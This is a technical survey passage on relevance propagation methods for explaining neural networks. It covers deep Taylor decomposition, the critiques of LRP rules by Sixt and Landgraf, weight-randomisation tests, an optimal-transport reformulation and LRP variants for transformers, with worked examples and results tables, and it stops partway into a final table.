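Many ways of dividing a neuron's relevance satisfy conservation, and Bach and colleagues had chosen their LRP rules mostly by heuristics. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive such rules from the function the network computes. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, became the usual theoretical justification for LRP.

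### A Taylor expansion at every neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a linear one. Take a point x̃ where the score is zero. Then

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

where ε collects the higher-order terms, and the i-th term of the sum is the attribution of feature i. Montavon and colleagues call x̃ the root point. It works like a reference input, but one chosen to suit the input at hand. In their illustration x is a photograph of a building and x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference x − x̃ contains only the building. A good root point removes the object and changes little else, which makes the nearest root a natural choice.

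Gradient sensitivity is the extreme case, where the expansion point is infinitesimally close to x in the direction of steepest descent. The score at the expansion point is then almost the same as the score at x, so the method leaves nearly the whole score undistributed.

Expanding the whole network at once works badly. Finding the nearest root takes many evaluations and can fail, and ε may contain a large part of the score. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists two further reasons from the literature. An imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter the output, in which case x − x̃ is tiny and uninterpretable, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy.

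Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. Treat the relevance Rₖ of neuron k as a function of the activations aⱼ in the layer below, and choose a root ã⁽ᵏ⁾ of that function. The layer below then gets

Rⱼ = Σₖ ∂Rₖ/∂aⱼ(ã⁽ᵏ⁾) · (aⱼ − ãⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The procedure starts with the output score and repeats this step down to the input. Each of these functions is much simpler than the whole network, so its roots should be easier to find.

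Montavon and colleagues work out the case of one hidden layer and an output that adds up the hidden activations. ReLU activations can't be negative, so their sum is zero only when all of them are zero. This is the only possible root, and it gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its own activation. For an active neuron k with sum zₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖxⱼ + bₖ, the roots are all the points where the sum is zero. Suppose we travel from x in some direction v until we reach one. The expansion at that root gives feature j the share

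Rⱼ←ₖ = wⱼₖvⱼ / (Σᵢ wᵢₖvᵢ) · Rₖ

These shares add up to Rₖ for every direction that leads to a root, so relevance is conserved. The choice of direction determines the propagation rule.

### From the possible inputs to a rule

Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to which inputs are possible. If the features can be any real numbers, the shortest route to a root follows the weights, v = w. This gives the w² rule:

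Rⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ² / (Σᵢ wᵢₖ²) · Rₖ

However, the nearest root may have negative entries, which ReLU activations can't have. For non-negative inputs, the search therefore covers only the segment between x and the point where every feature with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. If the bias isn't positive, the sum at that point isn't positive either, so the segment must contain a root. The direction is vⱼ = xⱼ for positive weights and 0 for the rest, so the shares are proportional to xⱼwⱼₖ⁺, which is the z⁺ rule.

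Pixels need a third version because their values lie between a lowest value l ≤ 0 and a highest value h ≥ 0. Here the search moves features with positive weights towards l and features with negative weights towards h. The resulting zᴮ rule makes the shares proportional to xⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − hⱼwⱼₖ⁻.

The first hidden neuron of implementation B is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with activation 1.5 at (1, 0.5). If its relevance is also 1.5, the two searches give:

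| Rule | Root point | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| z⁺ | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

The w² rule gives the two features equal relevance although x₂ is half as large as x₁, and its root lies outside the unit square. Inside the square, x₁ + x₂ is zero only at the origin, so the z⁺ result is the only one possible for this neuron.

The second hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has many roots in the square. The z⁺ rule uses the root (2/3, 1/3) and divides the activation of 0.5 into (1/3, 1/6). The root (1, 0) would give (0, 0.5), and (0.5, 0.5) would give (0.5, 0). Knowing that the inputs are non-negative doesn't help us choose between these roots. Sixt and Landgraf make the same objection in general.

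Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden neurons learned to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit was always a distractor between 4 and 9. They kept all biases at or below zero, so the derivation applied exactly. Sensitivity analysis put considerable relevance on the empty border, and expanding the whole network near its closest root lost a large fraction of the score. The w² and zᴮ rules conserved the score, as Montavon and colleagues had proved, and the zᴮ maps covered the digits more completely. But all four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, so the case for the zᴮ rule depends mainly on how the maps look.

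### Deeper networks and the missing root points

With several hidden layers, a neuron's relevance depends on both its activation and how the layers above use it. Montavon and colleagues introduce relevance models to approximate this dependence. The usual model needs no training and assumes that Rₖ = cₖaₖ, where cₖ is a positive constant. The constant cancels when we compute the shares, so we can apply the one-layer rules at every depth without calculating a root point.

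For implementation B, this assumption determines the result. The hidden activations h₁ and h₂ are 1.5 and 0.5 at (1, 0.5), and the output is h₁ − h₂. The z⁺ rule keeps h₂ at 0.5 and lowers h₁ to 0.5, so the first neuron gets relevance 1 and the second gets 0. The constant for the first neuron is then 1/1.5 = 2/3, and the inputs get relevance (2/3, 1/3), as in the table of LRP rules.

But the supposed constant varies with the inputs. The first neuron's relevance equals the score, h₁ − h₂. Below the ceiling, this is h₁, so the constant is 1. Above the ceiling, the relevance doesn't change with the inputs, so an exact expansion around any point with x₁ + x₂ > 1 gives (0, 0). The attribution of (2/3, 1/3) therefore comes from the approximation, not from Taylor's theorem.

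Sixt and Landgraf show that this is a general problem. A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions, connected sets of inputs with the same gradient. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point is in the same region as the input, but otherwise its error can be arbitrarily large. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root point may lie, so the method is still limited by the small regions that made it hard to expand the whole network at once.

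Non-positive biases don't solve the problem either. Montavon and colleagues require them because they guarantee a root at the origin. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero at the origin, but only because the neuron is inactive there. The gradient is (0, 0) at the origin and (1, 1) at the input, so the origin is in a different linear region from the input.

Sixt and Landgraf calculated the root points implied by LRP-0, LRP-γ, the w² rule and the z⁺ rule. They used 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. Under every rule, some root points had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay in another region. Some produced exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain that output. A test on an untrained network can refute a general guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often the rules fail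 in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

### Fixed and moving root points

Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases in which we respect the regions, depending on whether the root points change when the input changes slightly.

If the root points are locally constant, they prove that

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

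where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The proof applies the product rule in each layer. A constant root has derivative zero, so what remains is ordinary backpropagation. The result is exactly gradient×input only if x̃ = 0 and R(0) = 0. For any other root it is the gradient times the distance from that root. Either way, it inherits the noise that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to remove.

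Besides a constant root, the formula's link to the gradient requires all neurons in the first layer to share the same root point x̃, although the method lets each neuron have its own. In implementation B, suppose the root of the output is fixed at h₁ = h₂ = 0.5. The relevance of the first hidden neuron then rises by 1 per unit of either input, and that of the second falls by 1. If both neurons use the same x̃, their contributions cancel and the attribution is (0, 0), consistent with the zero gradient. If the first uses (0.9, 0.6) and the second uses (0.8, 0.7), both in the right region, the attribution is (−0.1, 0.1).

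When the root points depend on the input, their derivatives also appear in the formula. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the method could then justify any explanation. They prove the formula and argue for this conclusion in prose, but we can check the conclusion directly for implementation B.

Let the root of the output set both hidden activations to r = 5 − 9h₂. At (1, 0.5) this gives r = 0.5, which is the root that the z⁺ rule uses, so the hidden neurons again get relevance 1 and 0. The second has nothing to pass on. The relevance of the first, as a function of the inputs, is now

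h₁ − r = 10(x₁ + x₂) − 14

It equals 1 at the input and falls to 0 where x₁ + x₂ = 1.4. Any point on that line can serve as the root, since the whole line is in the same linear region as the input. Three such points in the unit square give:

| Root point | Attribution of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | (3, −2) |

Every attribution sums to the score of 1, and every root is a true root in the correct region. Any other pair that sums to 1 also has a root on the line, although some of these roots lie outside the square.

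The theory gives no reason to reject r = 5 − 9h₂, although nobody would choose it in practice. Sixt and Landgraf note that a set of axioms uniquely determines Shapley values, while deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. They also considered replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as the softplus, which would allow roots anywhere. But each layer would then add another order of derivative, so a network with n layers would need n-th derivatives, and it is unclear how these behave.

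The z⁺ rule can still be useful without a derivation, but its users then need other evidence that its maps describe the network.

### Randomising the weights

One simple test is to damage the network and see whether the map changes. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test popular in 2018. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, one layer after another from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that shows what the network learned should change in all these cases.

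They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient×input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (a method that weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer) and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that also discards negative signals at each ReLU). The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers became random, although the network could no longer classify anything. Methods that multiply by the input were harder to judge by eye, because their maps can still resemble the photograph after the underlying values have changed.

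In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf extended this criticism to LRP. They found that several of the propagation rules, including z⁺, produced the same map even after they randomised the last layer, and they identified the reason.

For one layer, write the shares that the z⁺ rule assigns as a matrix, with one column for each neuron that passes relevance down. All the entries are non-negative, and if the biases keep nothing, each column sums to 1. For example:

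| | from neuron 1 | from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to neuron 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| to neuron 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the relevance for two classes starts on different neurons, as (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, it becomes (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) one layer down. Each further layer with the same matrix multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.3. After five layers they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), too close for a reader to tell the classes apart.

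In general, products of such positive matrices quickly approach a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. That vector depends on the lower layers. The upper layers can only change the overall scale of the map, and that change disappears when software rescales the map for display.

LRP-0 avoids this because its shares can be negative. With columns (3, −2) and (−1, 2), each of which also sums to 1, the difference between the two classes grows fourfold with every layer instead of shrinking. The cancellations that make LRP-0 maps noisy therefore also preserve the information about the class, and a rule that removes all of them loses that information along with the noise.

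Mixing rules helps to some extent. Sixt and Landgraf discuss a combination that Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed in 2020, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z⁺ in the convolutional ones. Its maps change with the class. Convolutional layers connect only nearby positions, so relevance from distant parts of the image doesn't mix much. But the convolutional part of the map is still nearly fixed, so if the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can only brighten or darken the map on an 8 by 8 grid.

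### A map that finds the right object

In 2022, however, Leila Arras and colleagues reported that the z⁺ rule was particularly good at highlighting the object that a question about a computer-generated scene referred to. They suggested that the convergence to rank one might matter only in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. For 1,000 cases they compared the map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer from the same category, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with the map for a different question about the same scene. Both average differences were small, but about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range with a different question as with a different answer. The maps also highlighted other regions when the question changed, while changing the answer made no visible difference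 in their examples.

Their explanation is that information about the question gets into the map by another route. The network attaches a numerical summary of the question to every pair of image positions and learns it together with the image features. The summary and the features therefore match best at the relevant object, which gives that object more relevance whatever the later layers do. The map would look the same if someone altered the final layers to make the network answer "sphere" for cubes. Highlighting the right object is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the answer.

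### What randomisation fails to measure

Alexander Binder and colleagues had noticed that methods which did well in the randomisation tests often did badly in removal tests, and vice versa. In 2023 they gave two reasons to distrust the randomisation tests.

First, a useless map can pass. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get a perfect result, because its maps before and after randomisation would have no correlation. Noisy methods get part of this advantage.

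Their second point is that a correct explanation shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. The activations below those layers stay the same, and neurons with large activations will probably contribute strongly to the new output too. For example, if two neurons have activations 10 and 1, and both get new weights from the same Gaussian distribution centred at zero, the first neuron makes the larger contribution with probability (2/π) · arctan(10), or about 94%. A correct explanation of the randomised network would therefore still usually favour the first neuron.

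This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, and against rejecting a method because some similarity remains. It defends the z⁺ rule less well. Even if we expect some similarity, we shouldn't expect the map to stay the same. The convergence to rank one also follows from the algebra of the rule, without randomising a network, and Sixt and Landgraf's comparison of answers leaves the trained weights unchanged.

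### Relevance as a flow with minimal entropy

The most recent attempt to give the rules a foundation does not use Taylor expansions. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) treat relevance as a flow through the network in which each hidden neuron passes on exactly what it receives. Many flows satisfy this condition, so Gibaru and Nyiri choose the one closest to a reference, a set of numbers ρⱼₖ on the connections, taken from the ordinary forward pass.

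The reference implies a share for each connection,

Kⱼₖ = ρⱼₖ / Σᵢ ρᵢₖ

If neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ in the proportions qⱼₖ instead, and everything is non-negative, it incurs a penalty of

Rₖ · Σⱼ qⱼₖ log(qⱼₖ / Kⱼₖ)

The sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when q and K are equal and positive otherwise. The first hidden neuron of implementation B has relevance 1. Taking its contributions of 1 and 0.5 as the reference gives K = (2/3, 1/3), and dividing the relevance equally would then give a penalty of 0.059.

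Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conservative flow minimises the total penalty, that this flow is Kⱼₖ · Rₖ on every connection, and that its penalty is always zero. They require only that the references entering each hidden neuron have a nonzero sum, and likewise for the explained output. Using the positive contributions as the reference gives the z⁺ rule, and a suitable weighting of positive and negative contributions gives LRP-αβ.

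LRP-0 uses the signed contributions, which need an extra condition on the signs because the penalty could otherwise be negative. Without this condition, the division (2/3, 1/3) for K = (2, −1) would have a penalty of −log 3.

The minimum is zero because a conservative flow can always follow the reference exactly. In most optimisation problems the constraints force a compromise, and we learn something from the solution that we didn't put in. Here they don't, so any rule that divides relevance in proportions that sum to 1 is the minimiser for its own proportions. To justify an equal division between x₁ and x₂, we would only have to set both references to 1. The reference now plays the role of the root point, and we can choose it with similar freedom. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful explanation.

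Still, the framework does produce some new results. One is a corrected LRP-αβ rule, which conserves relevance even at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. They also prove that LRP-0 attributions can jump when a single ReLU switches on, while z⁺ attributions remain continuous there. (All the rules can jump when a different neuron wins a max-pooling step.)

In an experiment with VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ was added to 40 photographs. The LRP-0 maps changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for z⁺. This is good evidence that the z⁺ rule gives steadier maps, as its supporters have long claimed.

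Measuring the distance differently produces a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. It compares the whole flow with the reference, connection by connection, instead of comparing proportions at each neuron, so the minimum is generally no longer zero. But the new rule violates implementation invariance in a way that the z⁺ rule doesn't, because its result depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged. In a small example by Gibaru and Nyiri with a score of 5, this rescaling increases the relevance through the neuron from 3.33 to 4.29, while the z⁺ rule gives 4 in both cases.

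### Experiments with the entropy-based rules

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16. In the table, "removal score" comes from a test that blurs image patches in order of relevance (higher is better). "Inside the animal" is the share of absolute relevance that falls on the cat or dog in a photograph. The last column is the rank correlation between the maps for the network's top two classes.

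| Rule | Kept by biases | Removal score | Inside the animal | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1), corrected | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

They also propose an activity-weighted rule. A neuron sends a share α of its relevance to its positive contributions and 1 − α to its negative ones, where α is its activation divided by the largest activation in the layer. Both shares are positive on VGG-16, so an input that lowered a neuron's sum can count as evidence in favour. Bach and colleagues avoided this fault by keeping the signs of the contributions.

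The Sinkhorn rule does worse than z⁺ in both the removal and localisation tests, and takes 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. A variant with a differently scaled reference nearly matches z⁺ on the removal score (0.427) but takes 93 seconds. Solving a harder optimisation problem has therefore brought no benefit on this network.

The flow can also show which hidden neurons carry the relevance of part of an image. On 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the z⁺ rule gave the head about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. Half the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these figures describe the flow under the z⁺ rule and do not test the channels' causal role.

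They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose hidden values can be negative. The z⁺ rule fails there because some neurons have only negative contributions, so it has nothing to divide their relevance among. The median loss is 45% of the score. The corrected version uses the negative contributions at those neurons instead and conserves the total. LRP-0 no longer equals gradient×input, because the activation function isn't ReLU and the method treats the normalisation layers as fixed. Their maps have a rank correlation of only 0.12, and LRP-0 does better on the removal test (0.216 against 0.063). The corrected z⁺ rule also scores 0.216, and the activity-weighted rule scores highest, at 0.249. If only the 10% most relevant pixels stay sharp, the network keeps its correct class for 47% of the photographs with the activity-weighted rule and 41% with the corrected z⁺ rule.

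The new derivation doesn't make the maps depend more on the network's later layers. On VGG-16, every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for the top two classes. Some similarity is natural, since these classes are often related and may depend on the same object, but LRP-0's lower similarity of 0.76 suggests that there was a difference to find. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that the class enters the other rules only through the output layer, which fits the rank-one result. LRP-0, the only rule whose maps clearly distinguished the classes, scored barely above a random map on the removal test. They note that maps covering the object do well on such tests, and a map can cover the object without showing why the network scored one class above another.

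## Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP's rules divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a sum. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image classifiers, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and a product has no terms among which to divide the relevance.

These products occur in attention. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. To update a token, an attention layer computes a query q from it, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each token i that it can draw on. For one entry of the values, the output is

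o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) and zᵢ = q·kᵢ/√m

where m is the length of the query. The attention weights aᵢ come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values, in which tokens whose keys match the query count for more. Between the attention layers there are ordinary layers of neurons and normalisation steps.

### Where the ReLU rules fail

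In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input sums to the score because doubling the input doubles the output. Doubling both factors of a product av quadruples it, and gradient×input then gives

a · ∂(av)/∂a + v · ∂(av)/∂v = 2av

so the relevance doubles at the product.

Normalisation has the opposite effect. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers therefore leaves the output unchanged, and gradient×input sums to zero. For example, normalisation turns every pair whose first number is larger, such as (3, 1), into (1, −1). Small changes to such a pair don't affect the output, so the derivatives are all zero and no relevance gets through.

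The softmax is awkward for relevance propagation because when all the logits zᵢ are zero, it still outputs equal, nonzero weights, and there is nothing to attribute them to.

In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed handling normalisation by treating the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the step linear. In the example, the first output is (x₁ − x₂)/2 divided by a fixed 1, so the inputs contribute 1.5 and −0.5.

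### Two rules for attention

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants too. Their method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), sends all the relevance through the values:

R(vᵢ) = (aᵢvᵢ/o) · R(o) and R(aᵢ) = 0

Samek and colleagues had already favoured this solution for the gates in older text networks. It preserves the total relevance, but it can't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another.

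Reduan Achtibat and colleagues objected to this omission, and their AttnLRP (2024) divides the relevance equally between the two factors:

R(vᵢ) = R(aᵢ) = ½ · (aᵢvᵢ/o) · R(o)

The weights' half then goes back through the softmax by a rule from a first-order Taylor expansion,

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

and each logit's relevance is again divided equally between the query and the key.

Suppose two tokens have logits 1.10 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows results for two pairs of values, computed without the small constants that prevent division by zero. Each leave-one-out score comes from removing one token from the average and giving the other all the weight.

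| | Values (4, 0) | Values (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 2 |
| CP-LRP, relevance of the values | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the values | (1.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the logits | (0.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| AttnLRP, total | 1.91 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out scores | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |

AttnLRP loses relevance in both cases. With equal values this is justified, because the output is 2 whatever the attention weights are, so the logits should receive no relevance. CP-LRP conserves the total, but it assigns the relevance that AttnLRP loses to the values. With values (4, 0), neither method shows that the second token lowers the output by taking attention away from the first. CP-LRP can't, because it holds the attention weights fixed, and AttnLRP doesn't here because it multiplies by a logit of zero.

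*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* defends the loss of relevance in the softmax by comparing it to the relevance that a bias term absorbs. Like a layer with a bias, the softmax has a non-zero output when its inputs are all zero.

### Both methods as modified gradient×input

Neither method needs its own backward pass. It is enough to rewrite a few operations so that their outputs stay the same but their derivatives change. Let const(u) be the number u, marked so that backpropagation treats it as a constant. The replacements are:

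| Operation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | (xᵢ − mean) / const(standard deviation) |
| Activation function g(z) | z · const(g(z)/z) |
| Attention product in CP-LRP | const(aᵢ) · vᵢ |
| Attention product in AttnLRP | ½aᵢvᵢ + const(½aᵢvᵢ) |

Multiplying the gradients from ordinary backpropagation by the activations then gives the LRP relevances. For AttnLRP, the derivative of the rewritten product with respect to aᵢ is ½vᵢ, and multiplying by aᵢ gives half the product, as the rule requires. The softmax needs no replacement, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient×input. *A Close Look* proves these equivalences. It also reports that the rewritten version of AttnLRP ran almost twice as fast as the original software on BERT, a language model from 2018, and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama 3 model.

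CP-LRP explains a modified version of the network. It is equivalent to gradient×input with the attention pattern and normalisation frozen at their values for the given input. The modified network gives the same output as the original for that input, but can respond differently to any change in it.

### The order of multiplication

LRP rules other than LRP-0 already violate implementation invariance in ReLU networks. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that AttnLRP's rule for products violates it too, and for a simpler reason. Take

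f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂x₃

at the input (2, 3, 4), where the score is 24. A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). With the first bracketing, x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12, which it divides into 6 and 6. With the second, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
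| Leave-one-out scores | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley values, zero reference | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The rule halves a factor's relevance at every product between that factor and the output, so its share depends on how deeply it is nested in the brackets. Setting any one factor to zero removes the whole score, so every leave-one-out score is 24. Integrated gradients from zero give 8 to each factor. Always holding the left-hand factor fixed, in the manner of CP-LRP, would give x₃ all 24 under both bracketings. This is consistent, but it gives nothing to x₁ and x₂, and nothing in the function justifies choosing x₃.

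In a trained network, relevance propagation can also give different attributions for two ways of computing the same function. Without the softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, (QKᵀ)V, which is equal to Q(KᵀV). You and your colleagues built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise small images of handwritten digits, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP attributions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, where an invariant method would have 1. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients were identical for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so an invariant method can still disagree with those scores. In standard attention, the softmax is applied between the two products, so they can't be regrouped in this way.

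### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. then compared the two methods on versions of BERT trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used two datasets, SST, which consists of short sentences, and IMDB, which has much longer reviews. For the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They also ran removal tests, in which the score should stay high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and fall quickly when the most relevant are removed first. For comparison, they included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the values.

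| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: least relevant first (higher is better) | SST: most relevant first (lower is better) | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: least relevant first | IMDB: most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
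| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.94 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with the leave-one-out scores, at 0.52 against 0.22. On IMDB, the difference almost disappears. You and colleagues say CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on removal tests, but their results support this only for SST. There, AttnLRP does better when the most relevant tokens are removed first and has a slightly larger gap between the two tests (0.83 against 0.79). CP-LRP does better on the other SST test and both IMDB tests.

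They blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation, and suggest two ways it could go wrong. Equal logits produce equal attention, a default that carries no information about the input, yet relevance still spreads over all the tokens. And if the logits are large but similar, a linear approximation around them can badly underestimate the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they switched the softmax rule off in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching it off in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 when it was off only in the first six. They conclude that the middle and later layers matter most. The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well, because switching the rule off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

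Leave-one-out scores are also a doubtful standard. On IMDB, both versions of LRP did far better than leave-one-out scores in the removal tests. A long review often makes its point several times, so masking one token changes little, and single-token scores are then a poor guide to the effect of removing many tokens. The correlations also have a technical weakness, because You et al. rescaled every map to sum to 1. If a map's total is negative, this reverses its signs and the sign of its correlation.

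AttnLRP does better on some models and CP-LRP on others in a test where the correct answer is more definite. *A Close Look* uses about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The methods explain why the model preferred the singular or plural verb, and they should assign the relevance to the subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. *A Close Look* applies the fixed-attention rule of CP-LRP to the whole network.

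| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient×input, unmodified | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

A larger model from each family gave the same order. Nobody has explained why GPT-2 differs from the other models, which have similar components. Unmodified gradient×input does no better than chance on GPT-2, so replacing those few operations makes a very large difference.

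### Relevance that goes to positions

An attention layer has no built-in sense of order, because a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Many transformers therefore add a position vector pᵢ to each token's vector eᵢ before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the position's share of the relevance. Entry by entry, it is

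R(pᵢ) = pᵢ/(eᵢ + pᵢ) · R(eᵢ + pᵢ)

and if we report only the token's share, the attributions no longer sum to the score. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, the positions received 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the relevance.

Whether this breaks conservation depends on whether the total includes the relevance assigned to pᵢ. For images of a fixed size, pᵢ is the same for every image, so it is a bias, and the usual definition of conservation includes the relevance assigned to biases. Bakish and colleagues add the position's share of the relevance to the share of the token at that position. But their final map keeps only the positive parts of both shares, so it may not sum to the score either.

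They also give an example in which a model's output depends only on the distance between two tokens. They call it unfaithful that existing rules assign zero to both tokens. But changing either token would not change the output, so the dummy axiom requires these zeros. The example shows that positions need their own attribution if one wants to explain their effect, but not that the tokens' attributions are wrong.

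Newer language models mostly use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these encodings, Bakish and colleagues assign half of the relevance arriving at the rotated queries and keys to position. On a version of Llama 2 trained on film reviews, maps of this positional relevance alone scored 0.771 on a removal test, almost the same as AttnLRP's 0.779, and the combined method scored 0.796. They take the positional score as a sign of how important positions are, but queries and keys also depend on the words, so a map made from their relevance isn't purely positional.

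For DeiT, the combined maps increased overlap with the objects in the images from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. But when the most relevant patches were removed first, the combined maps did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

### Good location, wrong total

Some vision transformers merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers or restrict attention to small windows. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extends LRP to these designs by sorting their operations into four kinds: linear maps, products, normalisation or gating, and rearrangements of the tokens. Each kind has one propagation rule, and if every step conserves total relevance, the whole network does too.

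Nishankar and colleagues had to choose between the two existing rules for attention. In their ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP retained 0.82. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the softmax rule located the object better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. They chose CP-LRP and accepted the worse localisation because they held that a map should decompose the score.

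Attributions can satisfy conservation without localising well, and vice versa, because localisation depends on where the largest attributions are, while conservation depends on the sum of all attributions. For example, subtracting the same number from every pixel's attribution can bring the total to zero without moving the maximum. Giving every pixel an equal share of the score conserves the total exactly but provides no information about location.

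Nishankar and colleagues found real cases of this when they applied AttnLRP to five hierarchical networks, using plain gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. "Location" is the share of images in which the most relevant pixel lay on the object. "Total" is the sum of the attributions divided by the score, and it should equal 1.

| Network | AttnLRP: location | AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: location | HiLRP: total |
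|---|---|---|---|---|
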